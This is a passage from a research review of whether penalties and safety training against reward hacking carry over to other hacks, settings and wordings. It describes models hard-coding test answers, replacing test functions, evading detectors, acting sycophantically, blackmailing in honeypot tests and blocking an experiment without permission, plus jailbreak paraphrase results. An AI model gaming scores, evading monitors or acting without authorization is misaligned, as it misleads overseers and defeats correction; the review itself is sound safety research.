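Khalifa and colleagues found that reward hacking spread from one family of hacks to another. After their models learned to tamper with files in the number puzzles of Countdown-Code, the researchers gave them programming problems from HumanEval, a standard benchmark, and checked whether they hard-coded the answers that the visible tests expect. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that hard-coded answers rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 4% to 41% for a version of the model specialized in coding.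 One model, asked for a number's largest divisor, wrote a function that always returned 1, with a comment saying that this would make the test pass.

Khalifa and colleagues take this as evidence that the models learned a disposition to exploit scoring rather than a particular technique. The change of technique supports that interpretation, but they presented the HumanEval problems in the same two-file format and much of the same wording as the puzzles, so some of the spread could depend on the format. A language model also judged which solutions were hard-coded, and its agreement with human reviewers was moderate to substantial.

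None of these results establishes that restraint would spread as hacking does. Rewarding hacks can teach a model that scoring programs have flaws worth looking for, which is useful against any scoring program, and penalizing one hack doesn't remove that knowledge. The shared-feature model assumes that penalties lower w just as rewards raise it, but experiments have to test that assumption.

### Penalties on a single family

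The benchmark that compared penalties with screening covers one family of exploits. Its researchers trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems that the environment scored by calling a function named run_tests(). The model could replace the real tests by defining its own run_tests() in its answer. It hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of attempts before training, and hacked in about 79% after 200 training steps without intervention.

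With a perfectly accurate detector, a penalty equal to the reward for a correct answer reduced hacking to about zero, and screening reduced it to 0.9%. The small difference arose because the detector flagged an attempt only if the code failed the real tests and passed the model's replacement tests, so neither intervention applied when the model solved the problem correctly but replaced the tests anyway. These attempts became more common under screening but showed little or no increase under penalties.

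The penalties restrained a behavior that the detector ignored, which is a kind of transfer. But the penalized and unpenalized attempts both replace the test function, so any effect on that shared act would carry over almost automatically. The result is therefore little evidence about transfer to hacks that use lookup tables or persuade judges.

The benchmark also shows that a detector's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well its penalties work. When the researchers flipped 10% of the perfect detector's labels, penalties from the resulting 90% accurate detector left an average hacking rate of 15%, because one of the three runs ended in heavy hacking. A probe (a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations) was only about 80% accurate during training, yet its penalties prevented hacking in every run. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the probe may have responded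 to precursors of hacking. If so, its penalties applied to more than the hack itself.

A language model judge was right only about half the time but caught roughly 85–95% of the hacks. Penalties based on its judgments still protected against hacking, but screening with the same judge failed in two of three runs. Coding performance fell under both interventions. Across the penalty runs, detector accuracy and final coding performance had a correlation of 0.75.

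In runs that ended in hacking, the detector's accuracy dropped by about 16 points over training, while in the other runs it changed little. One model's answers grew unusually long, and the judge was less accurate on long answers. The researchers also saw more superfluous comments and misleading explanations in code that escaped detection, though they regard this as more speculative. There were too few such runs to tell whether the model was evading the detector, but the pattern resembles rerouting, where the model keeps the same hack and changes how it looks.

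The researchers built other loopholes, including one that let the model modify tests shown in the prompt. They do not report testing the penalized models on these, so the benchmark has no held-out family.

Countdown-Code has a held-out family of hacks, hard-coding on other programming problems. In practice its penalties covered only one family, because the model almost always tampered in the same way. As the penalty for tampering increased, hard-coding fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on a set of harder problems from LeetCode.

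This is the best evidence that penalties on one family of hacks can reduce another, but it compares models trained with and without penalties. Before this training, the model hard-coded 3% of its passing HumanEval solutions. Training without penalties raised that rate by 35 percentage points, and training with the largest penalty raised it by 12. The penalty prevented about two thirds of the increase but did not bring hard-coding below its starting rate.

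A simple explanation is that successful tampering spreads to hard-coding, and a penalty reduces the reward for tampering, so there is less tampering to spread. This doesn't require the model to learn a general lesson about cheating. Whether penalties would also remove a hard-coding habit the model already had is a separate question, which matters to developers who find several kinds of hack in a finished model.

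Khalifa and colleagues got an even better result in the puzzles by removing the hacked examples from the fine-tuning data. Hacking then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than under any other intervention. They also tried inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction to use the loophole to the training prompt and later remove it. The model hacked almost every time with the instruction and almost never without it. This method can protect a model in ordinary use, but the model still hacks when given that instruction.

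Instructions can discourage more than one kind of hack at once. Roth and colleagues had five models play three TextArena games with both a hidden solution and a planted bug, and either told them to follow the rules or explicitly forbade hacking. The models hacked less when the instruction was stricter, but even the explicit prohibition did not stop it entirely. They report one combined rate for the two hacks, so the instructions may have reduced one much more than the other.

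### Which hack comes next

Similarity between hacks may not determine which one a model turns to after developers block another. In their rerouting experiment, Lyu and colleagues forecast where the model would turn by multiplying how often it already produced each judge-fooling pattern by how often the judge accepted that pattern, a product they call exposure. Exposure does not measure how similar the patterns are, yet three of the four forecasts were right. Forecasts from the judge's acceptance rate alone would all have been wrong.

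One pattern could also displace another without any blocking. In four runs, the researchers had prepared the model with two patterns, and the one the judge accepted less often took hold first because the model produced it more. In three of those runs, the other pattern had replaced it by the end of training. A hack can therefore become rarer because the same judge accepts another hack more often. If one hack declined after a penalty, developers would need to check the other before calling the result correction.

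### The nearest test of broader coverage

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing one kind of hack with several. It studies sycophancy, in which a model gives up a correct answer when the user disagrees; length bias, in which it pads answers because the reward model prefers long ones; and code gaming, in which it hard-codes outputs or manipulates tests.

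Their method first trains two systems against each other. One model, the Hacker, learns to get high scores from a reward model without being caught. A classifier, the Auditor, reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability A that a response is genuine. The researchers then freeze the Auditor and train the model they actually want to improve with the reward

r' = r × A^γ

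where γ sets the severity. If γ is 2, a response that the Auditor rates at 0.9 keeps 81% of its reward, and one that it rates at 0.2 keeps only 4%. This is a penalty that grows with the detector's suspicion.

The researchers trained the Auditor on one domain, or on all three, and measured hacking in each:

| Auditor trained on | Sycophancy | Answer length (tokens) | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
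| No Auditor | 72.4% | 347 | 61.3% |
| Sycophancy | 38.4% | 178 | 48.2% |
| Length bias | 42.1% | 162 | 51.6% |
| Code gaming | 54.8% | 246 | 19.6% |
| All three | 39.2% | 165 | 21.4% |

Sycophancy and length bias look closely related here. Training the Auditor on length bias reduced sycophancy by 30.3 points, which is 89% of the reduction from training it on sycophancy itself. Code gaming is less closely related, since training the Auditor on sycophancy reduced code gaming by 13.1 points, only 31% of the reduction from training it on code gaming itself.

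These figures don't show whether penalizing more families helps with an unseen one. The Auditor trained on all three domains did almost as well in each as a dedicated Auditor, which suggests that broad coverage reduces performance only slightly, but there was no held-out domain left to test it on. A direct test would train one Auditor on sycophancy and another on a mixture of sycophancy and length bias, with the same number of examples, and evaluate both on code gaming. Beigi and colleagues don't report that comparison, and they don't say that they kept the number of examples fixed when they combined the domains.

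In this experiment too, the detector seems to carry over rather than the model's restraint. An Auditor trained on sycophancy can still detect some padded answers and reduce their reward, so a hack the Auditor wasn't trained on still gets penalized. It detected very little code gaming, with an AUC (the chance that it ranks a random genuine response above a random hack) of 0.58, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Some of the 13.1-point reduction may come from weaker rewards overall. The cross-domain results don't include a measure of helpfulness or correct code, so they can't rule out a loss of legitimate behavior.

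The same study gives a reason not to infer how restraint spreads from how hacking spreads. A Hacker trained only on code gaming became more sycophantic, rising from 36.2% to 58.7%, while one trained on length bias reached only 41.8%. By this measure, sycophancy is closer to code gaming than to length bias. But the Auditor trained on length bias reduced sycophancy much more than the one trained on code gaming. These results don't contradict each other, because the first concerns a model's behavior and the second a classifier's judgments. Still, a developer who used the Hacker results to decide which hacks to penalize would choose badly for the Auditor.

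No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied the number of penalized exploit families while keeping the number of penalized examples fixed. Khalifa and colleagues used a similar control when teaching models to hack. They held the fine-tuning set at 2,000 examples and varied the share of hacks among 5%, 10% and 20%, and the models trained on the smallest share were the slowest to start hacking. A penalty experiment could also fix the number of examples but vary the number of families instead. Djinn could supply the families, but the experiment would also need a model that uses many of them during reinforcement learning. EleutherAI had trouble producing one because its Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless the prompt asked them to.

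## Correcting against one benchmark or several

Developers who want to correct a model usually try several training methods and keep the one that does best on a test. If the test covers only one kind of misbehavior, they may keep a method that fixes only that kind. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents search for training methods that reduce ten alignment failures, including reward hacking, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. In a few runs, a single benchmark determined which method won.

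For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a method and wrote a program to implement it, including any training data. The program had about 30 minutes on one GPU to train a small open model, and a separate evaluator tested the result on three to five benchmarks. The agents saw the benchmarks' names and scores but not the test questions. The rules also barred them from training on benchmark data or on the output of a stronger model. One more benchmark stayed hidden from them throughout the search.

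### Headroom and the geometric mean

The evaluator measured each benchmark by headroom closed, the share of the gap between the model's starting score and a perfect score that training removes:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 closes 50% of its headroom, and a drop from 0.6 to 0.5 counts as −25%. This measure puts benchmarks with different starting points on one scale, but it magnifies changes on benchmarks where the model already scored well. A five-point gain closes 10% of the headroom from a baseline of 0.5 and 50% from a baseline of 0.9.

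The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. For three benchmarks, that is the cube root of the three shares multiplied together. If the model fails to improve on even one benchmark, the score is zero.

In the duration task, whose counts are invented, suppose the developers score a correction on test editing, hard-coding and early exits, and still hold out persuading the judge. A perfect score on any of the three scored hacks means that the model never uses it.

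| | Test editing | Hard-coding | Early exits | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow suppression | 93% | 0% | 0% | 31% | 0 |
| Rerouting | 93% | −180% | −80% | −56% | 0 |
| Broad correction | 93% | 80% | 80% | 84% | 84% |

Using the geometric mean prevents a large gain on one hack alone from outscoring a modest gain on all of them. An ordinary average could allow this because it gives some credit for suppressing a single hack.

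The geometric mean also gives the agents a reason to work on their weakest benchmark. Doubling the share closed on any one of three benchmarks raises the overall score by 26%, and going from 10% to 20% is usually easier than going from 45% to 90%.

### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in text that a model processes, such as a web page or the output of a tool. The normal search used three benchmarks for this: Open Prompt Injection and two sets of attacks from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players try to extract a secret from a model or hijack its response. The hidden benchmark was InjecAgent, in which the attack reaches the model through the tools it uses.

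Chen and colleagues then ran one team of agents with Open Prompt Injection as the only benchmark. They retrained the winning method and tested it on all four:

| Benchmark | Decided the winner | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|
| Open Prompt Injection | Yes | 70.9% |
| Tensor Trust, extraction | No | −11.9% |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | No | 2.0% |
| InjecAgent | No | 69.4% |

The normal search closed a geometric mean of 79% of the gap on the first three benchmarks. No share can exceed 100%, so its winning method must have closed at least 49% on each. This means a method that works on all three exists, and the single-benchmark team had no reason to look for it. But the agents in the normal search were trying to improve the Tensor Trust scores, so their success there isn't evidence of generalization.

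InjecAgent is the only benchmark that neither team targeted, and the single-benchmark method did almost as well on it as on the benchmark it targeted. Chen and colleagues show this result in a chart, but they discuss only the two Tensor Trust results and conclude that the method was specific to one benchmark's surface features. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with a gain of 69.4% on a benchmark with a different format.

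Another possible explanation is that the correction carried over to a new format but not to a different kind of attack. Open Prompt Injection and InjecAgent both hide an instruction inside material the model is working on, while Tensor Trust's players type their attacks directly into the game. One run and four benchmarks are too few to settle which explanation is right.

### Jailbreaks

The jailbreak experiment was larger. A jailbreak wraps a harmful request in something meant to get past the model's refusal, such as a role-play. Three teams of eight agents each worked on the same model, Phi-4-mini, and differed only in their benchmark. Together they proposed 1,188 methods and trained and scored 453. The median agent's best method did well on two of the three benchmarks:

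| The team's only benchmark | Headroom closed by the median agent's best method |
|---|---|
| HarmBench | 69.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 24.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 79.2% |

Chen and colleagues tested each team's winner on three scores the team had not worked on. For every team, the winner's average score was within 0.03 of the untrained model's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

That average could hide an improvement against attacks, because one of the three scores is the share of harmless prompts the model answers, as Chen and colleagues explain in a caption. A method that made the model refuse more prompts of every kind could raise both attack scores and lower this one, leaving an average change of about zero. However, they report that one score rose and the other two fell. At least one of the two that fell must come from an attack benchmark, so no winner improved on both attack benchmarks it hadn't been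 chosen for.

This is better evidence than the prompt-injection run, since the same thing happened with three different benchmarks and hundreds of methods. But there was no fourth team of eight agents working on several benchmarks at once. The nearest comparison is the normal jailbreak search, where five agents worked on HarmBench and two sets of JailbreakBench attacks. They reached a geometric mean of 67%, and their top method also beat the untrained model on StrongREJECT, which was hidden from them.

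In the normal searches, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. If the methods had no real effect on the hidden benchmarks, this would happen about once in a thousand times. But Chen and colleagues ran single-benchmark searches for only two of the ten failures, so we don't know whether one benchmark would have been enough for the other eight.

Chen and colleagues also checked prompt-injection methods with Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents scenarios to provoke bad behavior and a judge rates the worst of it from 1 (safest) to 10. The untrained model scored 8.7. A method from the bottom of the normal search's ranking scored 7.8, one from the middle 2.5 and the winner 2.1. A good score across several benchmarks therefore predicted safer behavior in a quite different kind of test, although most of the gain came by the middle of the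 ranking. They do not report the same audit for the single-benchmark winner.

### The reward-hacking benchmarks

For reward hacking, the agents trained Qwen3.5-2B, a model with about two billion parameters. Their benchmarks used three kinds of test:

- **Revealed reward:** the prompt reveals what will earn the reward, which may differ from what the user wants.
- **World-affecting reward:** the model's pursuit of reward also has consequences outside the conversation.
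- **Rubric tampering:** the model can alter the checklist that determines whether it has finished its work.

The reward tests came in multiple-choice and free-form versions. The hidden benchmark came from MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text-adventure games in which the model chooses between earning points and behaving ethically.

The agents closed 96% of the headroom on reward hacking, the most for any of the ten failures, and tried only 44 methods. The other searches tried 151 to 221 methods and closed 26% to 82%. The top reward-hacking method also beat the untrained model on MACHIAVELLI, but the paper shows the size of that improvement only in a chart, with no score or interval in its text. Some of the correction therefore carried over, but readers can't compare the amount with the 96%.

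The score may be high partly because the tests have a lot in common. Chen and colleagues required each benchmark to differ from the others in its domain, source of data, scorer or interaction setting, but did not require a different kind of hack. A model that learned to ignore any mention of reward in the prompt might do well on most of these tests without becoming any less likely to edit a test file.

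MACHIAVELLI is also an odd test of reward hacking. A player who earns points by betraying another character has behaved badly but hasn't necessarily exploited a flaw in the scoring, since the game may award points for betrayal. Improvement on MACHIAVELLI is evidence that the model gives less weight to reward when it conflicts with ethics. It doesn't show whether the model would also stop writing lookup tables, and none of the tests has the model write code for a flawed scoring program.

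The correction may also have weakened the model's mathematical ability. The winning method lowered the model's score on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics, by 10 points. The evaluator accepted the method because the capability check compared confidence intervals, and with only 200 problems, a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to fail. Broad correction requires that legitimate behavior not degrade by a similar amount, and this check was too coarse to establish that.

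### More data or a different objective

Varied training data might improve several benchmarks at once. Chen and colleagues tested part of this idea on sycophancy by restarting the search with limits on what the agents could use. In two of the runs, the agents could use only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses. One of these runs allowed only public datasets, copied without changes. The other also let the agents write templates, build synthetic examples and use the model's own responses.

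In another run, agents had the same free choice of data and could also use a KL term, which penalizes the model for differing from a frozen copy of itself. Agents can use this against sycophancy by giving the copy a question without the user's opinion and giving the trained model the same question with the opinion. Training then pushes the model to answer as though the user hadn't expressed a view. The KL term compares the probabilities of every possible next token, whereas imitation gives the model one response to copy.

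These are the best results from each run. The last two columns give separate results for two of the benchmarks. One covers feedback on users' work, and the other, ELEPHANT, covers judgments of users' conduct.

| What the agents could use | Geometric mean | Feedback | ELEPHANT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, public data only | 6.0% | 41.0% | 1.5% |
| Fine-tuning, free choice of data | 4.5% | 37.0% | 1.1% |
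| Fine-tuning and KL term, free choice of data | 18.7% | 61.9% | 12.9% |
| No restriction | 26.4% | 67.7% | 33.3% |

Letting the agents choose their own data didn't help when they could only fine-tune by imitation. Adding the KL term accounted for about two thirds of the difference between that run and the unrestricted one. In the unrestricted run, the agents often shifted the frozen copy's internal activations to make it less sycophantic, then trained the model to match it.

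Testing on a single benchmark would have been misleading. Fine-tuning with public data did about 60% as well as the unrestricted search on feedback, but less than 5% as well on ELEPHANT. A developer who tested only feedback could reasonably have decided that better training objectives weren't worth the effort.

Chen and colleagues ran each condition once, and their other experiments suggest that chance has a large effect on the results. When they removed parts of the agents' setup, such as the shared forum, the sycophancy results shifted by about six to nine points, and they say that repeating a single condition produced a larger spread. So the 1.5-point difference between public and free data means very little, and even the 7.7-point difference between the KL run and the unrestricted run could be chance. The 14-point improvement from adding the KL term is harder to attribute to chance. Chen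 and colleagues also didn't test these winning methods on the hidden benchmark, so the results show how well the methods did on the benchmarks the agents were working on, not whether they generalized.

The experiment is weaker evidence about the effect of variety. Agents that were free to choose their data could have built varied training sets, but Chen and colleagues don't measure how varied the sets were. Imitation also differs from a penalty because it trains the model on good responses without directly making bad ones less likely. The result still suggests that broadening the examples may achieve little if the training signal is poorly suited to the failure.

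The amount of data had little relation to success either. Chen and colleagues extracted the training-set size from the descriptions of 1,449 methods and compared it with the methods' scores. For seven of the ten failures, the rank correlation was between −0.12 and +0.11. The other three were higher:

| Failure | Rank correlation | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | +0.66 | The best tenth of methods used only 4% more examples than the worst tenth |
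| Power seeking | +0.64 | The average rose from 286 examples in the worst tenth to 530 in the best |
| Reward hacking | +0.44 | Only 34 methods, with very wide intervals |

These comparisons make it less likely that the best methods did better simply because they trained on more examples. But the methods also differed in their objectives and settings, so adding examples to one fixed method might still help. For reward hacking in particular, there are too few methods to conclude much.

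Giving the agents varied starting ideas didn't help. In another jailbreak experiment, Chen and colleagues gave some teams five different ideas from human researchers, one for each agent, and other teams a single shared idea. The mixed teams started with an effective number of about 3.7 kinds of method, compared with 2.8 for the single-idea teams. In the second half of the search, both were down to about 1.3, and neither did better than teams given no idea. The agents were all trying to raise the same score, and they settled on much the same kind of method.

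### From choosing a method to penalizing a hack

The benchmarks in these experiments helped choose among trained models, whereas a penalty affects training. If the developers of the duration task use test editing as a benchmark, they compare finished models and keep the one that edits tests least. This can produce a general correction only if one of the training methods has already produced one.

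Few of the methods resembled a penalty for reward hacking. Only 2 of the 1,601 relied mainly on reinforcement learning, because the agents had so little training time. Two other techniques were closer to a penalty. Preference optimization, which makes a rejected response less likely relative to a preferred one, was the main method in 28% of cases. Terms that directly make unwanted words less likely appeared in 19%.

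Still, the number of benchmarks may have affected the training data too. The agents built their examples for the benchmarks they had to improve, so an agent with three benchmarks may have written three kinds of example, and some of the benefit may have come from that variety. If so, the experiments are more relevant to penalties than they first appear, but Chen and colleagues didn't hold the training data fixed or count the kinds of example in it.

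The normal search also tested methods on more questions than the single-benchmark search did. Benchmarks averaged about 200 questions, so using three gave the agents roughly three times as much feedback. This difference probably doesn't explain the results. With 200 questions, the standard error of a score is at most about 3.5 points, which is far too small for a 70.9% closure of headroom to be luck. The single-benchmark methods therefore did improve performance on the benchmark they were tested on. A closer comparison would still use 600 questions from one benchmark and 200 from each of three, with the same number of agents.

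All the single-benchmark searches trained models with fewer than four billion parameters, and larger models might learn more general lessons from the same training. Chen and colleagues ran searches on models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters, but scored ten kinds of behavior together, leaving no unseen kind to test. Their results show that different failures don't always improve together. On the 32-billion-parameter model, 116 of 340 submissions improved all ten scores, while 135 worsened the score for help with harmful tasks. Searching for improvements on nine kinds and testing the tenth would have come much closer to testing whether penalizing many kinds of reward hack produces general correction.

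The hidden benchmarks in the main searches were also closer to the training problem than a held-out exploit family would be. Chen and colleagues chose benchmarks that test the same underlying mechanism in a new domain, scenario or format. They note, for example, that a model that lies under pressure may need a different fix from one that follows an instruction to lie. Their ten successes out of ten are therefore mostly evidence that a correction can carry over to new settings for the same kind of failure.

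## Varying the environment and the wording

Developers can widen coverage without finding any new exploit family, by penalizing the same hack in more environments and under more phrasings.

The shared-feature model suggests what to expect. Suppose developers penalize test editing in M settings, with the same force g in each. Penalties in all M settings push down the hack's own number θ and the shared number w (strength s), but each setting's marker (strength t) gets a push only from its own setting. The falls in the logits are:

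- Test editing in a training setting: ηg(M(1 + s²) + t²)
- Test editing in a new setting: ηgM(1 + s²)
- Lookup tables in a new setting: ηgs²M

This table gives the last two as a share of the first, with s = 0.2 and t = 1.

| Settings with penalties | Test editing in a new setting | Lookup tables in a new setting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 84% | 3.2% |
| 25 | 96% | 3.7% |

Penalizing test editing in more settings makes its correction transfer much better, but it has little effect on lookup tables, whose share cannot exceed s²/(1 + s²), or about 3.8%. As with families, dividing a fixed amount of penalty among more settings doesn't change how much the unpenalized hack declines. Almost all the experiments that vary a model's surroundings come from safety training.

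### Training on scenarios like the test

The most detailed of these experiments concern honeypots, which are test scenarios that offer a model an unethical way to reach its goal. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic tried to correct its Claude models on three honeypots. In the blackmail test, the model handles a company's email and learns that an employee is about to wipe the model and is having an affair. The second test gives the model a chance to sabotage research, and the third a chance to frame someone for a crime.

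The blackmail test puts a model under unusual pressure. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, which introduced the test, reports that the designers deliberately closed off every route to the goal except blackmail, and that models preferred ethical routes when they had them. Misbehavior on the honeypots isn't reward hacking, because the honeypots have no flawed scoring procedure to exploit. The experiments matter here because they change the training data in several ways and run the same three tests each time.

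Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios that closely resembled the tests. Claude wrote tens of thousands of them, the model responded, and a judge kept only the responses that showed the desired behavior. That left about 10,000 transcripts, or 30 million tokens. Training on them reduced the average rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%.

The researchers then changed the responses by adding an instruction to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) during sampling, for example to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to be open about uncertainty. They removed the instruction before training. In the new responses, the model still avoided the unethical option, but it was more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation instead of ignoring that option. With the best instruction, misbehavior fell to about 3%, and with about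 85 million tokens of such data, it fell to about 1%.

| Training data | Average misbehavior on the three honeypots |
|---|---|
| No added training | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, filtered responses (30M tokens) | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, better-reasoned responses (about 30M tokens) | about 3% |
| Similar scenarios, better-reasoned responses (about 85M tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice to users (3M tokens) | about 1% |
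| Advice to users, without the final rewrite | 19% |

Kutasov and colleagues got similar results when they repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in every dataset, so a larger training set doesn't explain the drop from 15% to 3%. More varied scenarios probably don't explain it either, since both datasets were variants of the same honeypots.

### Training on advice to users

In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma, and the model only talks about it and has no tools, no goal of its own and nothing to gain from misbehaving. One user, a security architect for a power grid, asks how much of the network an automated defense should be able to cut off without human approval. The model discusses the trade-offs and declines to choose a number, because that decision belongs to the people who run the grid.

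A model trained on three million tokens of this advice did as well on the honeypots as one trained on 85 million tokens of similar scenarios. The advice-trained model also did better on an older version of Anthropic's automated audit, which covers a much broader range of misbehavior. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that training on the similar scenarios didn't improve performance on the held-out audit. That training mostly made the honeypots less useful as a warning of misbehavior elsewhere.

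Two released models fit this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on the similar scenarios and hardly ever blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not train on those scenarios. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4.

Variety alone does not seem to explain the advice data's success (see the last row of the table). To produce the data, Claude drafted a scenario from a section of its constitution (Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave), revised the prompt, and wrote a response under an instruction to follow the constitution. It then rewrote the response with the relevant section in view. Without the final rewrite, misbehavior was 19%, only three points below the untrained model. The scenarios were as varied and as far from the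 honeypots as in the full dataset, so neither property was enough without better responses. Leaving out the prompt revision raised misbehavior only to 2%, which was within the error bars.

The effects of better responses and stated reasons are harder to separate. The final rewrite could have improved the judgment in a response, the explanation of that judgment, or both. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the advice works because it teaches ethical reasoning rather than correct answers. But the responses that led to 19% came from a model instructed to follow the constitution, so many of them probably gave reasons too. This suggests that the quality of the reasons mattered, rather than just their presence. The experiments don't include a direct test, which would remove the explanations from the rewritten responses and train on the recommendations alone.

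Most of these experiments trained models to imitate good responses rather than penalizing bad ones, though Kutasov and colleagues say they have used the same prompts in reinforcement learning with similar effects. An equivalent for the duration task would be conversations in which a programmer with a deadline asks whether to hard-code the last failing test, and the model explains why not. The researchers say they neither claim nor believe that their methods would reduce the risk of a model learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it. The four-outcome example gives one reason to agree, since a model that starts out reluctant to use a lookup table still earns a reward of 1 each time it uses one.

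### Tools that nobody needed

One experiment comes closer to isolating variety in the environment. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of its safety training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools, whereas the honeypots have the model act through tools. Anthropic ran a scaled-down version of this training on a smaller model, and misbehavior on the honeypots fell slightly but soon leveled off, even as training continued.

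Kutasov and colleagues started from the base model underlying Claude Sonnet 4, after some initial fine-tuning, and trained it with reinforcement learning on several mixtures of environments. The baseline environments covered many topics, but most had the same form, in which a user made a harmful request or attempted a jailbreak, with either no system prompt or a short, simple one.

For the other mixtures, the researchers changed some of these environments by adding definitions of tools the model could call and writing longer, more varied system prompts. Some of these prompts described a situation in which it would supposedly be acceptable to help with the harmful request. The user's message stayed the same. The tools were never useful and a human user was always present, so the new environments still didn't look much like the honeypots.

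Models trained with the changed environments in the mixture improved faster on the honeypots. Kutasov and colleagues call the gain "small but significant" when presenting the result, but they write in their introduction that these environments "substantially reduced" misbehavior. They show the size of the gain only in a chart of scores during training. Faster improvement is a more modest result than a lower final rate, since the baseline might catch up with more training.

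This is good evidence that surroundings matter, because the requests were identical and there were no rewritten answers to imitate. It is less clear that variety caused the gain. The tool definitions and the system prompts changed together, so either could have produced all of it. Both also made training more like the honeypots, which have tools and detailed system prompts, so a single tool definition copied into every environment might have worked just as well. Some of the new system prompts also made the harmful request harder to refuse, so the model may have learned from harder cases rather than more varied ones.

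Under the shared-feature model, the absence of tools may have marked the training setting. A model trained to refuse harmful requests only when it had no tools could learn a restraint that partly depended on their absence, and adding even useless tools during training would weaken that dependence. For reward hacks, changing the folder layout or the test runner would be similarly easy, because developers don't need to find a new exploit or write a new task.

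*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that chat training might not transfer to agents for reasons beyond the presence of tools. Agents also receive different inputs, produce different outputs, interact with their surroundings over many steps and process information differently. An unused tool definition changes only the inputs. The paper describes the size of the resulting gap as unclear.

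### Is one environment ever enough?

A correction can sometimes spread from a single environment. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) tested defenses for agents that use tools over several turns. The researchers set up each defense on the same 55 file-system tasks, then tested it without further adjustment in eight other tool environments, including a database, a code-hosting service and a shopping site. Without a defense, attacks on the three models succeeded 41% to 63% of the time. The researchers' own defense, ReDiR, reduced the overall rates to between 0% and 7%, close to its rates in the file system. An earlier defense reduced them to between 16% and 34%.

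Both defenses had the same narrow coverage, so the difference between them must come from the methods. ReDiR conditions each action on the whole interaction so far, and an attack may unfold in much the same way whether the tools belong to a file system or a shop. If so, developers would gain little from adding environments. But the result isn't direct evidence about penalties, because ReDiR changes how the agent produces its actions.

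A model can also pass one set of tests and still misbehave in other scenarios. According to Anthropic, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used the auditing tool Petri to look for new failures. In one scenario, a model works as a research agent at an AI company, and its team goes ahead with an experiment the model has objected to. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs, and Opus 4.8 did so in 5 of 20.

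The Claude models always told the team what they had done, which makes this a milder failure than blackmail and arguably a different kind. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce bad behavior and refined this one partly against Claude Opus 4.5, so they warn against using the rates to rank models. The results do show that a model can score perfectly on the old scenarios and still frequently take unauthorized action in a new one.

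### The same request in other words

Phrasing is the easiest part of coverage to vary, since developers only need to reword a prompt. Whether rewording is necessary depends on how well a correction learned in one wording holds in others. Researchers have measured this for refusals of harmful requests.

In *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024) had a language model paraphrase each of 100 harmful requests about 1,000 times, without instructing it to get around refusals. GPT-4 gave an unsafe answer to at least one paraphrase for 41% of the requests, GPT-3.5 for 66%, and Gemma 2 27B for 36%.

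Those percentages sound worse than they are, because one failure in a thousand is enough to count. In a separate test, GPT-4o refused all 100 requests in their original wording. At least one paraphrase worked for 67 of them, but on average only about 22 paraphrases in 1,000 worked. GPT-3.5, which answered 29 of the original requests, failed on about 264 paraphrases in 1,000. Addepalli and colleagues suspect that the newer models had trained on the original requests. If so, the training carried over to most other wordings but not all, though the models differ in too many ways to be sure.

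*Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024) reports that refusal training generally carries over from one language to another, but often fails when a request is put in the past tense. Fine-tuning on past-tense requests fixed the problem. The paper's hypothesis is that models represent the same concept similarly across languages but need different representations for different tenses. Translation would probably seem like the larger change to a person, so developers who choose phrasings by how different they look could spend most of their effort on variation that the model already handles.

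More recent work separates the effect of wording from chance. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, tested five models on 370 harmful requests, each in a standard wording and four others: a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question. Between 5% and 13% of the requests got a safe answer in the standard wording and an unsafe answer in at least one of the others. To check for random variation, the researchers gave two of the models each request in its standard wording five times. The answers were often worded differently, but no safe answer became unsafe.

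No wording was the most dangerous for every model, and most of the statistically significant changes made models safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, gave unsafe answers to 14.9% of requests in the standard wording and to a smaller share in each of the other four. But different requests got unsafe answers in different wordings, so 27.8% of requests got an unsafe answer in at least one wording. A developer who compared only the average rates would conclude that rewording was harmless or even helpful.

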